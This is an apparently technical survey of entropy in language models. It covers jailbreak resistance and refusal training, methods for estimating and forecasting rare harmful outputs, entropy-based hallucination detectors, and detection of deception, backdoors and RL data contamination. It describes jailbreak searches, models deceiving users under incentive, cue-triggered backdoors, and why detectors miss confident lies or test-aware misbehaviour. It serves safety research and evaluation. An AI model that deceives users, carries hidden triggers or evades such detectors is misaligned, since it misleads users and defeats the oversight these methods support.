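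Developers can keep an agent's behavior varied during training and still limit that variation in use. A simulator such as AppWorld lets an agent make mistakes without lasting damage, and a lower sampling temperature can make the finished agent more predictable. Raising the temperature, however, can't fully restore variation that the policy lost in training. Even a developer who wants a nearly deterministic agent therefore has a reason to prevent entropy from collapsing during training.

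## How often harmful outputs occur, and whether tests can reveal them

Suppose a model refuses a dangerous request 98 per cent of the time and gives a harmful answer the other 2 per cent. A person who keeps asking will need 50 attempts on average to get a harmful answer. If training raises the refusal rate to 99.99 per cent, the average rises to 10,000. Lower entropy therefore makes a model safer when its most likely response is safe, but it makes the remaining harmful answers harder for testers to find.

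### Refusals have lower entropy than harmful answers

*Safety Instincts* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested four instruction-tuned models on 1,000 jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to get around a model's safety training. It compared the average token entropy of the refusals with that of the harmful answers. The last two columns of the table show the share of attacks each model resisted before and after a training method based on the difference in entropy.

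| Model | Entropy of refusals | Entropy of harmful answers | Resisted before (%) | Resisted after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.48 | 1.16 | 84.3 | 99.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.67 | 1.16 | 95.6 | 100.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.91 | 1.41 | 84.7 | 98.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.65 | 1.02 | 82.8 | 99.9 |

The average entropy of harmful answers is 0.6 to 1.0 standard deviations higher than that of refusals, so the two groups overlap. If both were normally distributed with the same spread, a random harmful answer would have higher entropy than a random refusal 66 to 76 per cent of the time.

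Shen and colleagues think safety training concentrates probability on a few refusal templates. Entropy was lowest at words such as "I cannot" and highest at words that signal a willingness to help. They conclude that the models "know" when to refuse. A simpler explanation for the difference in entropy is that refusals are short and formulaic, while a harmful answer has to cover a subject, which the model could do in many ways. Comparing harmful answers with harmless ones of similar length and detail would help separate the two explanations.

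The SIRL training method uses the negative of a response's average token entropy as its reward. The model writes four responses to a prompt, and GRPO reinforces those with below-average entropy. If three refusals have an entropy of 0.5 and a harmful answer has 1.1, each refusal gets a learning signal of +0.58 and the harmful answer gets −1.73. The method needs about 15,000 prompts and no labels. DPO, which needs labels, raised resistance to between 96.0 and 98.2 per cent.

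When Shen and colleagues reversed the reward to favour high entropy, resistance to attacks fell to 72.1 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B and 76.3 per cent for Qwen2.5-3B, while random rewards changed little. Scores on mathematics and code mostly held steady or improved under SIRL. Attacks that adapted to the trained model succeeded more often, and resistance to one of them was as low as 71 per cent on a Qwen model.

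These results show that lowering entropy can make an already aligned model refuse harmful requests more reliably. They provide less evidence about whether it still answers harmless ones, since a model that refused everything would resist every attack. With longer training, the models started to refuse some harmless questions, so Shen and colleagues stopped training after 30 steps. A weaker KL penalty raised resistance to 99.7 per cent but lowered a general reasoning score by 5.6 points.

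### Confidence rewards favour the most uniform response

SIRL's reward contains no information about harm. *No Free Lunch* proves that maximizing this reward is the same as minimizing policy entropy, so SIRL improves safety only if the model's low-entropy responses are the safe ones.

*No Free Lunch* trained base models with rewards of this kind, and their accuracy in mathematics usually rose for about 20 steps and then declined. Much of the early gain came from better formatting. Qwen2.5-3B put its answer in the wrong format on 67 of 496 problems before training and on 3 after 20 steps. Ignoring format, it answered 291 problems correctly before training, 289 after 20 steps and 261 after 40. Instruction-tuned models, which started with lower entropy, gained little or nothing.

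*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) found the same rise and fall with several rewards that a model generates from its own outputs, some measuring confidence and others measuring agreement among repeated responses. According to the paper's theory, all of these rewards sharpen the model's initial distribution, which helps if the model's confidence matches correctness and fails badly if it doesn't. The timing of the collapse depended more on the starting model than on the training settings, though training on small datasets avoided collapse. The paper therefore suggests using the number of steps before collapse to predict how much a model would gain from ordinary reinforcement learning.

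In *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Khattar, Rashid and colleagues (2026) tested how rewarding a model for agreement among its responses affects its safety. In the method they studied, a model keeps learning from the questions it receives while in use. It writes 64 responses to each question, and the training program rewards those that match the most common answer.

Such a vote can turn a slight preference into a strong one. Suppose the program counts each response as either a refusal or help. Refusal wins about 93 per cent of the votes if a model refuses 60 per cent of the time, and help wins about as often if it refuses 40 per cent of the time. Training would then push two fairly similar models in opposite directions.

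Khattar and colleagues trained five instruction-tuned models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters on a mixture of mathematics problems and harmful requests. They used three sets of harmful requests, which gave 15 combinations of model and request set. After training, the share of harmful responses fell in 13 combinations, stayed the same in one, and rose from 82 to 94 per cent in the other, which used Qwen2.5-1.5B.

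They summarize this as amplification of whatever the model already does, but one of their results doesn't fit. Qwen2.5-0.5B responded harmfully to 74 per cent of one set of requests before training and to none afterwards. Their account of the voting may explain this. The program took the end of each response as its answer, and refusals tend to end in the same few ways, while the endings of harmful responses vary. If 47 of 64 responses are harmful but all end differently, 17 refusals with the same ending win the vote. The reward therefore strengthens the kind of response with the most uniform endings, which isn't always the most common kind.

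This favours safe responses in models that have learned standard refusals. It would favour harmful responses if those were the uniform ones, as when an assistant always agrees with a user's false claim in the same words.

In all 15 combinations, the training also left accuracy on the mathematics problems 1.5 to 14 percentage points lower than training without the harmful requests did. One model often called a problem a classic and gave the answer 0, even when that was wrong. When Khattar and colleagues mixed in harmless instructions instead, three models became more likely to comply with harmful requests, perhaps because the training rewarded compliance in general.

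### When less diversity goes with more harm

Nahin, Askari and colleagues (2026), in *Less Diverse, Less Safe*, found that harmful outputs were more common when entropy was lower. They studied systems that generate several candidate responses and then select one with a reward model or a tree search. They searched automatically for prompts that made the candidates less diverse and steered them towards harmful content. The correlation between entropy and the rate of harmful outputs was −0.61 for Gemma3-27B, −0.68 for Mistral-7B, −0.72 for Llama3.1-8B and −0.84 for Qwen3-8B.

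These correlations don't show that low entropy caused the harm, because the search selected for both. An existing search method that didn't target diversity left entropy roughly constant. That method, with a reward model choosing among eight candidates, produced harmful outputs about as often as the first search on two of the four models.

| Model | Harmful outputs, existing method (%) | Harmful outputs, search for low diversity (%) |
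|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 99.6 | 99.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 97.3 | 97.6 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 36.8 | 46.5 |
| Gemma3-27B | 74.9 | 92.6 |

The higher rates for Llama and Gemma suggest that reducing diversity may add to the danger. A plausible mechanism is that a selector can reject a harmful candidate only if it has a safe one to choose. Suppose each of eight candidates is harmful with probability 0.5, independently of the others, and the selector picks a safe one whenever it can. The final response is then harmful only 0.4 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if all eight candidates are always identical.

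If the selector prefers harmful candidates, diversity makes a harmful final response more likely. The final response is then harmful 99.6 per cent of the time with independent candidates and 50 per cent with identical ones. In the experiments, replacing the general reward model used as the selector with one of two safety-focused ones cut Llama's rate from 46.5 per cent to 27 or 30 per cent. Generating more candidates didn't help, and Llama's rate rose from 35.7 per cent with two candidates to 47.3 per cent with sixteen.

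*Safety Instincts* and *Less Diverse, Less Safe* also use "entropy" to mean different things. Shen and colleagues average the entropy of the model's next-token distributions along a single response. Nahin and colleagues pool the tokens of all the candidates and compute the entropy of the token frequencies. Pooled entropy can be high even if the model has no randomness, because a long text uses many different words.

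| Policy | Average token entropy | Pooled entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Always the same 5-token refusal | 0 | 1.61 |
| Always the same 50-token harmful answer | 0 | 3.91 |
| Two 50-token harmful answers, equally likely, with no shared tokens | 0.01 | 4.61 |

(The table assumes that no token occurs twice in the same response.)

The studies also made different comparisons. Shen and colleagues compared safe and harmful responses from the same model under attack, while Nahin and colleagues compared sets of candidates as a search changed the prompts. Both results can hold for one model. When the model usually refuses a prompt, its refusals are uniform and its rare harmful answers have high entropy. When it reliably complies, the harmful candidates may all be alike. Low entropy therefore shows that the model responds consistently, but not whether its response is safe.

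### What a clean test can rule out

A harmful behaviour's elicitation probability is its chance of appearing in one sampled response. If that probability is one in a million, 10,000 test responses have only about a 1 per cent chance of including the behaviour, but we would expect it about 100 times in 100 million uses.

Testers who find nothing can still calculate an upper limit. For small $p$, the chance $(1-p)^n$ that $n$ independent responses all miss the behaviour is close to $e^{-np}$. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

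$$p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n} .$$

If a test samples $n$ responses and finds none harmful, the upper limit on the probability of a harmful response is about $3/n$. Any higher probability would have produced at least one harmful response in more than 95 per cent of such tests. After 10,000 harmless responses, the limit is 0.0003, which allows up to 30,000 harmful outputs in 100 million uses. Lowering the limit to one in a million takes about three million harmless responses. If the program that judges the responses misses half of the harmful ones, the limit doubles to $6/n$.

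The limit applies only to prompts like those in the test. Testers also have to decide whether to use many prompts or sample many responses to each of fewer prompts. Suppose the average probability of harm is 0.0001. The table gives the chance of finding the harm with 10,000 responses, first when every prompt has this probability, and then when one prompt in 10,000 always produces harm and the others never do.

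| How the harm is spread | 10,000 prompts, 1 response each | 100 prompts, 100 responses each |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly over all prompts | 63% | 63% |
| On one prompt in 10,000 | 63% | 1% |

A low-entropy policy gives nearly identical responses when sampled repeatedly on the same prompt, so it is better to test new prompts than to sample more responses to the same one.

### Forecasting from the riskiest prompts

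A test can reveal more if it measures the probability that each prompt elicits a harmful response, instead of recording only whether one response was harmful. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses the highest of these probabilities to predict how the model will behave on many more prompts.

Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in $n$ exceeds. Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability into a score, $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$, which rises with $p$. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that the logarithm of the share of prompts above a high score often falls along a straight line, $\ln(1/n) = a\psi + b$. They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it. Converting back to probabilities gives

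$$-\ln Q(n) = C\,n^{-k},$$

where $C$ and $k$ are constants that follow from $a$ and $b$. The left side is the surprise of the harmful behaviour on the riskiest prompt in $n$. It shrinks by the same factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold.

Suppose the riskiest prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of one in a million, and the riskiest in 1,000 has one in 10,000. The surprise has fallen by a third, and the method predicts it will fall by another third with each further tenfold increase in the number of prompts.

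| Number of prompts | Surprise on the riskiest prompt (nats) | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.8 | 0.000001 |
| 1,000 | 9.2 | 0.0001 |
| 10,000 | 6.1 | 0.002 |
| 100,000 | 4.1 | 0.017 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.7 | 0.065 |

If the pattern holds for all prompts, a test of 1,000 prompts with one response each has about a 0.1 per cent chance of showing the behaviour, while a million prompts would produce it about once. The forecast gives warning of this risk before anyone has seen a harmful response.

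Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models from 2024, mostly by measuring the probability of one harmful sentence about a dangerous substance. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast results for 10,000 to 90,000. The predicted maximum was within a factor of ten of the true one 72 per cent of the time, and 86 per cent when they used 900 prompts to predict the result for 90,000. The average error was still 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some forecasts were far off.

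For safety, an underestimate is worse than an overestimate. The method underestimated the maximum in 34 per cent of cases, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. The simpler method's average error was also larger, at 2.4 orders of magnitude.

In a more realistic test, they sampled whole responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for useful harmful content. In 75 per cent of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether any prompt's elicitation probability would exceed 0.5. Another test measured how often the model chose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions under different system prompts, the standing instructions a developer gives a model. The predicted maximum was off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method.

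The forecasts covered at most three orders of magnitude and assumed that users would send the same kinds of prompts as the testers. Because the line depends on only ten prompts, one unusual prompt can shift it. The method also works only if the tail is smooth. If a model behaves harmfully only when a prompt contains a rare cue, and no test prompt comes close to containing it, the ten highest probabilities will not reflect that risk.

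### Estimating very small probabilities

Forecasts like these require accurate elicitation probabilities, which take many samples to measure when harm is rare. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) first used brute-force sampling. They gave five safety-trained models 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak. They compared 10,000 responses sampled at a temperature of 1 with the response each model wrote when it always chose its most likely token.

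| Model | Requests with a harmful most-likely-token response (%) | Requests with at least one harmful response in 10,000 samples (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6 | 99.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6 | 74.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6 | 63.9 |
| Phi-4 | 1.0 | 27.1 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3 | 17.9 |

The last column probably includes some mistakes by the model that judged the responses. If that judge wrongly flagged one harmless response in 10,000, about 63 per cent of the requests would appear to have at least one harmful response even if the tested model never produced any. The rate for Olmo-3-7B shows that the judge can't have made this many mistakes on every model's responses, but the error rate may differ between models.

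To estimate the probabilities with fewer samples, Angell and colleagues use importance sampling, an established statistical method for rare events. They make an unsafe version of the model by shifting its internal activations, sample responses from that version, and give each one a weight that corrects for the change. If the original policy is $\pi$, the unsafe version is $q$, and $h(y)$ is 1 for a harmful response and 0 otherwise, the estimate from $k$ samples is

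$$\hat p = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x)}{q(y_i \mid x)}\, h(y_i) .$$

Suppose the original model gives a harmful response with probability 0.0001 and the unsafe version with probability 0.5. If we sample 500 responses from the original model, there is only a 5 per cent chance that any are harmful. If we sample 500 responses from the unsafe version, about 250 are harmful. Their weights average 0.0002, so the estimate of the original model's probability is about 0.0001.

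The estimate is reliable only if the unsafe version's harmful responses resemble the original's. If the unsafe version almost never writes the harmful responses typical of the original, most estimates will be too low, and an occasional one will be far too high. To reduce this risk, Angell and colleagues mix some of the original model's probabilities into the unsafe version and can switch back to the original partway through a response. They choose the settings using a tenth of the requests.

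Their estimates generally matched those from 10,000 ordinary samples but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The method also worked for sycophancy and hallucination, and it saved the most samples when the behaviour was rarest. But 10,000 samples provide only a rough check at low probabilities. Ten harmful responses in 10,000 give an estimated probability of 0.001, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0.0005 to 0.0018. And 10,000 samples are too few to confirm the method's estimate of $5 \times 10^{-12}$ for one request to Phi-4.

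Harmless-looking changes in wording had a large effect on how likely a model was to produce harmful output. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to defeat any safeguards. For one request, Phi-4's estimated probability of producing harmful output was about one in a million with the original wording and 0.19 with the riskiest rewording. At those rates, ten thousand samples of the original would probably have shown no harm, while ten samples of the rewording would have had an 88 per cent chance of revealing it. The highest of 25 estimates is likely to be somewhat too high, but ordinary sampling confirmed that the rewordings with the highest estimates produced harm sooner.

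They then used the estimates for 30 per cent of the rewordings to predict the highest risk among the rest, and the predictions were accurate. This was a fairly easy test, because a random split puts rewordings of the same request in both groups.

The method requires access to the model's weights, and so far Angell and colleagues have tested it only on single responses from models that don't write out their reasoning.

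### How concentration removes, hides or fixes a harm in place

Suppose a response depends on a single choice between refusing and giving harmful help. Halving the sampling temperature squares the odds of harm, which makes whichever outcome was already more likely even more likely. Training that sharpens the policy can have a similar effect.

| Elicitation probability, before → after | Expected in 10,000 tests, before → after | Expected in 100 million uses, before → after |
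|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 → 0.0000000001 | 0.1 → 0.000001 | 1,000 → 0.01 |
| 0.001 → 0.000001 | 10 → 0.01 | 100,000 → 100 |
| 0.9 → 0.988 | 9,000 → 9,880 | 90 million → 98.8 million |

In the first row, concentration almost eliminates the harm. In the second, it prevents 99.9 per cent of the harmful outputs, but a test that would previously have found about ten would now miss the remaining 100. The model is safer, but its developers no longer have those examples to help them correct it. In the last row, the harmful answer was already the most likely one, and after concentration the model gives it almost every time.

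Llama-3.1-8B shows these effects. Of the 313 requests, 74 per cent produced at least one apparently harmful response in 10,000 samples at a temperature of 1. If the model always takes the most likely token, five requests (1.6 per cent) produce such a response every time, and the other 98.4 per cent never do, however often a user repeats them. This is a strong argument for a low temperature if users repeat the same wording, but a weaker one if they rephrase, since a small change in wording can make harm much more likely.

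Even a model with no randomness can occasionally produce harmful outputs, because rare inputs can trigger them. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied rare outputs in small models that always chose the most likely token. They looked for tokens that the models produced on between one in 100,000 and one in a billion random inputs, and checked the true rates on about 4.3 billion inputs. With about 65,000 model runs, importance sampling over the inputs gave the best estimates.

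Wu and Hilton also tried fitting a distribution to the model's internal activations and extending it to rare values. This method was less accurate but still better than ordinary sampling, and it doesn't require finding an input that triggers the behaviour. That could help with testing a model that misbehaves only when it detects that it is in real use, because testers may never find the cue. However, the models they studied had at most four layers, and the outputs were single tokens rather than harmful answers or actions.

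Concentration also changes which prompts account for the harm. Suppose 999 prompts have an elicitation probability of 0.001 and one has 0.9. With one response to each, the expected number of harmful responses is 1.9, and slightly more than half come from the 999. If concentration squares each prompt's odds, the expected number falls to 0.99, and 99.9 per cent of it comes from the single risky prompt. A test of 100 randomly chosen prompts has a 10 per cent chance of including that prompt, but anyone who discovers it can get the harmful response almost every time.

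A constant failure does make corrections easier to test. Once developers have found the prompt, they can reproduce the harm with a single response and quickly check whether a correction works on that prompt. If a failure occurs once in a million responses, they would need about three million responses without it to be reasonably confident that a correction had lowered its rate at all.

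## Entropy as a warning sign of errors, deception and faulty training

Tests can estimate how often a model goes wrong, but a user needs to know whether a particular response is wrong. Entropy-based detectors give each response an uncertainty score and flag those with the highest scores. They catch some mistakes because models are often less certain when they are wrong, but they miss mistakes that a model makes with confidence.

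### How the detectors work

The detectors that use the least compute need only one response. A program records the token entropy at each position as the model writes, then uses the average or the maximum as the score. This adds almost no compute, because the model has to calculate the probabilities anyway.

Semantic entropy, the entropy of sampled responses grouped by meaning, takes more compute to measure. A program samples perhaps ten responses to the same question and flags the question if their meanings vary widely. In 2024, Farquhar and colleagues published a version of this method in *Nature* for detecting confabulations, which are false answers that change arbitrarily from one sample to the next. If a model makes the same mistake every time, its semantic entropy is zero and the method misses it.

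Researchers usually judge a detector by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), here the chance that a random bad case gets a higher score $s$ than a random good one, with ties counting as half:

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = P(s_{\text{bad}} > s_{\text{good}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(s_{\text{bad}} = s_{\text{good}}) .$$

Suppose two wrong answers have scores of 0.9 and 0.3, and two right answers have scores of 0.5 and 0.1. There are four ways to pair a wrong answer with a right one, and the wrong answer has the higher score in three of them, so the AUROC is 0.75. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

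A detector with a good AUROC can still raise many false alarms when bad responses are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 responses are bad, and the scores of good and bad responses follow normal distributions with the same spread. At an AUROC of 0.8, a threshold that catches 50 of the bad responses also flags about 1,160 good ones. At an AUROC of 0.6, catching 50 means flagging about 3,560 good ones.

### When every sample gives the same answer

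Post-training often makes a model's responses more alike, which weakens any detector that relies on differences between them. *The Alignment Tax* measured this on TruthfulQA, a set of 790 questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. The study sampled ten responses of at most 40 tokens to each question. It put two responses in the same group if they shared enough pairs of neighbouring letters, and a second model judged which answers were right.

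On 40 per cent of the questions, all ten responses fell into one group. Semantic entropy is zero on all of these questions, so it cannot distinguish right answers from wrong ones, and its AUROC is exactly 0.500. Average token entropy, measured on a single response, had an AUROC of 0.603 on the same questions, which is better than chance but too weak to rely on.

The 0.500 follows from the definition of AUROC, so the experiment's real finding is how often all the responses agree. On the other 60 per cent of questions, where the responses differed, the two methods were almost equal, at 0.572 for semantic entropy and 0.587 for token entropy. Over all 790 questions, semantic entropy reached 0.548 and token entropy 0.599.

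To find out where the agreement comes from, the study compared models at different stages of training on the first 200 questions.

| Model | Stage | Questions with one group (%) | Average number of groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B to Zephyr | Base | 0.0 | 9.28 |
| | Supervised fine-tuning | 1.5 | 8.63 |
| | DPO | 4.0 | 8.01 |
| Llama-3.1-8B to Tülu 3 | Base | 0.0 | 9.46 |
| | Supervised fine-tuning | 0.0 | 9.02 |
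| | DPO and RLVR | 0.5 | 9.31 |
| Qwen3-14B | Base | 1.0 | 9.26 |
| | Finished model | 28.5 | 3.58 |

*The Alignment Tax* concludes that DPO, not supervised fine-tuning, causes the collapse, but the evidence is weak. In Zephyr, the rise from 1.5 to 4.0 per cent amounts to five questions, and the average number of groups fell about as much during fine-tuning as during DPO. In Tülu 3, the number of groups went up after DPO and RLVR. The largest collapse was in Qwen3-14B, but its developers have not released a version with only supervised fine-tuning, so the comparison can't show which stage caused it.

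The comparison shows that preference training doesn't always make responses uniform. Tülu 3's developers used preference data from many subjects, corrected for a bias towards long answers, and followed DPO with RLVR. Zephyr's developers used a single dataset of 60,000 preference pairs. Both used a β of 0.1, so that setting doesn't explain the difference. The study didn't vary the other parts of the training one at a time, so it doesn't isolate their effects.

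Token entropy changed differently from response diversity. In the Zephyr models, token entropy fell from 1.18 nats to 1.06 after supervised fine-tuning and to 0.78 after DPO. The final model was therefore still uncertain about many individual tokens, which explains how token entropy can provide some information even when ten sampled responses agree.

The 40 per cent figure depends heavily on the test for whether two responses are the same. Changing the threshold for shared letter pairs moves it between 29 and 59 per cent. With embeddings instead, 79 per cent of the questions had all their responses in one group. On the first 200 questions, letter pairs gave 28.5 per cent, while two-way entailment, the usual test in semantic entropy, gave only 6 to 9 per cent. Entailment tends to separate paraphrases, so its figure is probably too low.

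A comparison of two embedding models raises a further doubt. One model put all ten responses in a single group on 78 per cent of 50 questions and the other did so on 92 per cent, but the correlation between their group counts for individual questions was only 0.03. The study treats this as two independent confirmations that responses are uniform. It also means that the models hardly agreed on which questions had more varied answers, which a detector would need to identify.

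The length limit also affected how often all the responses to a question fell into one group. When Qwen3-14B's responses were grouped by letter pairs, this happened for 32 per cent of questions at a limit of 40 tokens, 10 per cent at 100 and 8 per cent at 200. Part of this drop occurs simply because longer responses differ more in wording. In a test of Mistral-7B with 200-token responses, semantic entropy based on entailment reached an AUROC of 0.639, so sampling can still help when responses are longer. All the models had between 3 and 14 billion parameters and ran with weights rounded to 4 bits, so the results may not carry over to larger models.

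Anyone can run the study's basic check on their own model without knowing the right answers. It involves sampling ten responses to each of a few hundred questions and counting how often all ten agree. If they often do, agreement is poor evidence that an answer is right.

### Getting more from a single response

Averaging token entropy over a response can hide a brief rise in uncertainty. In *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*, Snel and Oh (2025) studied responses from four open models in which annotators had marked every invented or contradictory passage. Entropy separated the first token of these passages from normal text with an AUROC close to 0.8. For later tokens in the same passage, the AUROC was barely above 0.5.

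A model that doesn't know where someone was born may be unsure which town to name, but once it has written the first part of "Springfield", the rest is nearly certain. The invented passages were typically six to eight tokens long, so most of an invented passage looks as confident as a true one. If the first token adds 2 nats of entropy in a 100-token response, the average per token rises by only 0.02 nats. Snel and Oh also found that the strength of the first-token signal varied greatly between responses.

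The Calibrated Entropy Score combines the average with the maximum so that one very uncertain token can raise the alarm. Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, start with a reference set of responses, ideally ones known to be right. They write $\hat F_0(z)$ for the share of tokens in this set with an entropy of at most $z$. For a new response with average entropy $\bar h$ and maximum entropy $h_{\max}$, the score is

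$$\mathrm{CES} = \sqrt{\hat F_0(\bar h)\,\hat F_0(h_{\max})} .$$

If the average is higher than 70 per cent of the reference tokens and the maximum is higher than 99 per cent, the score is $\sqrt{0.70 \times 0.99} \approx 0.83$. The score uses ranks rather than nats, so it always lies between 0 and 1, which makes it easier to compare across models.

They tested the score with ten models on eight sets of questions, generating 500 responses for each of the 80 combinations. The table gives AUROCs averaged over the eight sets for two of the ten models, one with open weights and one available only through an interface. Kernel language entropy is a variant of semantic entropy that uses degrees of similarity instead of separate groups.

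| Detector | Responses needed | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average token entropy | One | 0.660 | 0.674 |
| Calibrated Entropy Score | One | 0.665 | 0.678 |
| Semantic entropy | Several | 0.637 | 0.578 |
| Kernel language entropy | Several | 0.675 | 0.640 |

The new score is about as good as methods that need several times as much computation. It beat semantic entropy in 72 per cent of the combinations, although a stricter test on the methods' ranks found no significant difference. But it improves on the plain average by only about 0.005, and that gain may not hold on new data. Villani and colleagues chose the best-ranked of 44 ways of summarizing the entropies, and they calculated AUROCs on the same responses that supplied the reference distribution.

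They also found that the entropies of right and wrong responses had differently shaped distributions in all 80 combinations, even after they removed any difference in the average. Each comparison pooled all the tokens from 500 responses, so even small differences would be statistically significant. The difference was typically small, at most 10 percentage points in the share of tokens below any given entropy level.

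The paper proves that the score's error rates shrink exponentially as responses get longer, if token entropies are independent and the distributions for right and wrong responses differ. The guarantee is too loose to help with ordinary responses. For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a threshold 0.1 nats above the normal average, the bound on false alarms is

$$e^{-2m(0.1)^2/(\ln 100{,}000)^2},$$

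where $m$ is the number of tokens. At 256 tokens this allows a false alarm rate of 96 per cent, and it takes nearly 20,000 tokens to bring the bound down to 5 per cent. The actual rate may be much lower.

The usefulness of token entropy also depends on the task. On the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, *The Alignment Tax* reports an AUROC of 0.724 for a response's maximum entropy. Answering only the half of the problems on which the model was most certain raised its accuracy from 84.4 to 93.2 per cent. Choosing the shortest half of the responses instead raised accuracy to 96.0 per cent, and adding entropy to length barely improved detection. Length was close to useless on TruthfulQA, so it can't replace entropy everywhere, but studies of entropy-based detectors should still compare them with simple baselines such as length.

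### Deception is different from error

An error is a false answer that a model gives without trying to mislead. *Confidently Deceptive* (Asad, Obadinma and colleagues, 2026) defines a response as deceptive if it systematically misleads to serve an aim other than giving the user truthful information. Error detectors rely on signs that a model lacks the knowledge to answer correctly, so they may miss deception by a model that has that knowledge.

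Entropy measures uncertainty about what the model will say, not about what is true. Suppose a model's evidence makes it 99 per cent likely that Canberra is Australia's capital. An honest policy that says "Canberra" with probability 0.99 has an entropy of about 0.06 nats if there is only one other possible answer. A policy that has learned to mislead the user and says "Sydney" with probability 0.99 has the same entropy. Sampling many responses doesn't help detect the lie, because the second policy repeats it nearly every time.

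Low-entropy falsehoods can also arise without deception. Training data may repeat a misconception so often that the model predicts it with near-certainty. Kim and colleagues found that RLVR can make a model more consistent in its wrong answers. Once a response contains a false claim, its later sentences may be easy to predict because they only have to fit that claim.

Asad and colleagues measured how token entropy changes when a system prompt asks a model for false answers. They tested Qwen3-32B, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4.7-Flash on 100 two-option scenarios about ethically difficult decisions. The table shows the change in average token entropy across the whole response, including its reasoning, compared with a neutral prompt.

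| Instruction | Qwen (nats) | GPT-OSS (nats) | GLM (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| State a falsehood plainly | −0.14 | +0.16 | +0.04 |
| Make a falsehood seem honest | −0.06 | +0.23 | +0.07 |
| Make it seem honest and claim maximum certainty | −0.07 | +0.18 | +0.08 |

Entropy rose in GPT-OSS and GLM and fell in Qwen, although Qwen's fall under the second instruction was within the range of chance. A detector that looked for only high entropy or only low entropy would therefore miss false answers from at least one model. The increases don't necessarily reflect deception. GPT-OSS and GLM wrote much longer responses when the prompt asked for a falsehood, and working out how to defend a false answer may involve less predictable text.

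Deception that nobody requested matters more for safety. Two other benchmarks, DeceptionBench and MASK, put the model in situations with a motive to mislead, such as selling a counterfeit product. A second model read each response and its reasoning and flagged the deceptive ones, in good agreement with human annotators. Asad and colleagues then compared two ways of finding the flagged responses. One used the average probability of the tokens that the tested model had written, a measure closely related to token entropy. The other used the probability that the tested model itself gave for its answer being factually correct.

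| Model and benchmark | AUROC, low token probability | AUROC, low stated belief |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, DeceptionBench | 0.60 | 0.88 |
| Qwen, MASK | 0.61 | 0.86 |
| GLM, DeceptionBench | 0.52 | 0.72 |
| GLM, MASK | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| GPT-OSS, DeceptionBench | 0.75 | 0.60 |

Stated belief worked better than token probability in all four tests of Qwen and GLM. The reverse was true for GPT-OSS, but that result comes from only about 30 deceptive responses. The models often defended an answer firmly while reporting that it was probably false. When the researchers showed the same answers to Qwen and GLM in a new conversation, without the original instructions, the models still rated the deceptive ones as less likely to be true.

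A model that misleads users might also misreport its beliefs when asked about them. These models had no apparent reason to misreport them, and no training had penalized them for admitting that an answer was false. The results show that asking a model whether an answer is true can reveal more than token probabilities do, but not that this would work on a model trying to avoid detection.

Both signals can fail on backdoored models. Other researchers had trained these models to answer yes-or-no questions wrongly whenever the user's message contained a harmless cue, such as a woman's name. The backdoor worked as intended in six combinations of model and cue. In five of them, token probability distinguished false answers from correct ones with AUROCs of 0.70 to 0.98. In the sixth, Qwen2.5-72B with the name cue, the AUROC was 0.45. The average token probability was 0.90 for false answers and 0.89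 for correct ones, and the model's stated belief was almost as high for false answers as for correct ones.

Asad and colleagues don't count most of these answers as deception, because the models' reasoning usually treats the false answer as true. The effect on a user is the same, though, because training taught the models a falsehood that the user could not detect from the models' probabilities or statements.

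### Finding questions the model has trained on

Entropy may also reveal something about how developers trained a model. If a benchmark's questions were in the training data, the model's score overstates its ability, and a model trained on a safety test might pass it without being safe elsewhere. Detectors designed for pretraining and supervised fine-tuning look for text that the model gives an unusually high probability. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from rewards for its own answers, so it may not give unusually high probability to the training questions or their reference solutions.

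Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training for Large Language Models*, first considered using low entropy as the sign. This proved unreliable because reinforcement learning also lowers entropy on questions the model has never practised. They then tested whether the model could leave its usual path. Their method, Self-Critique, has the model solve a problem, shows it that solution and asks for a different one. The token entropies along the two solutions form two sequences, $E_1$ and $E_2$. The score is

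$$\cos(E_1,E_2) \times \frac{\min(|E_1|,|E_2|)}{\max(|E_1|,|E_2|)},$$

where the cosine measures how similar the sequences are, after adding zeros to the end of the shorter one. If the cosine is 0.9 and the solutions are 400 and 500 tokens long, the score is 0.72. A high score suggests that the model is repeating a path that training rewarded.

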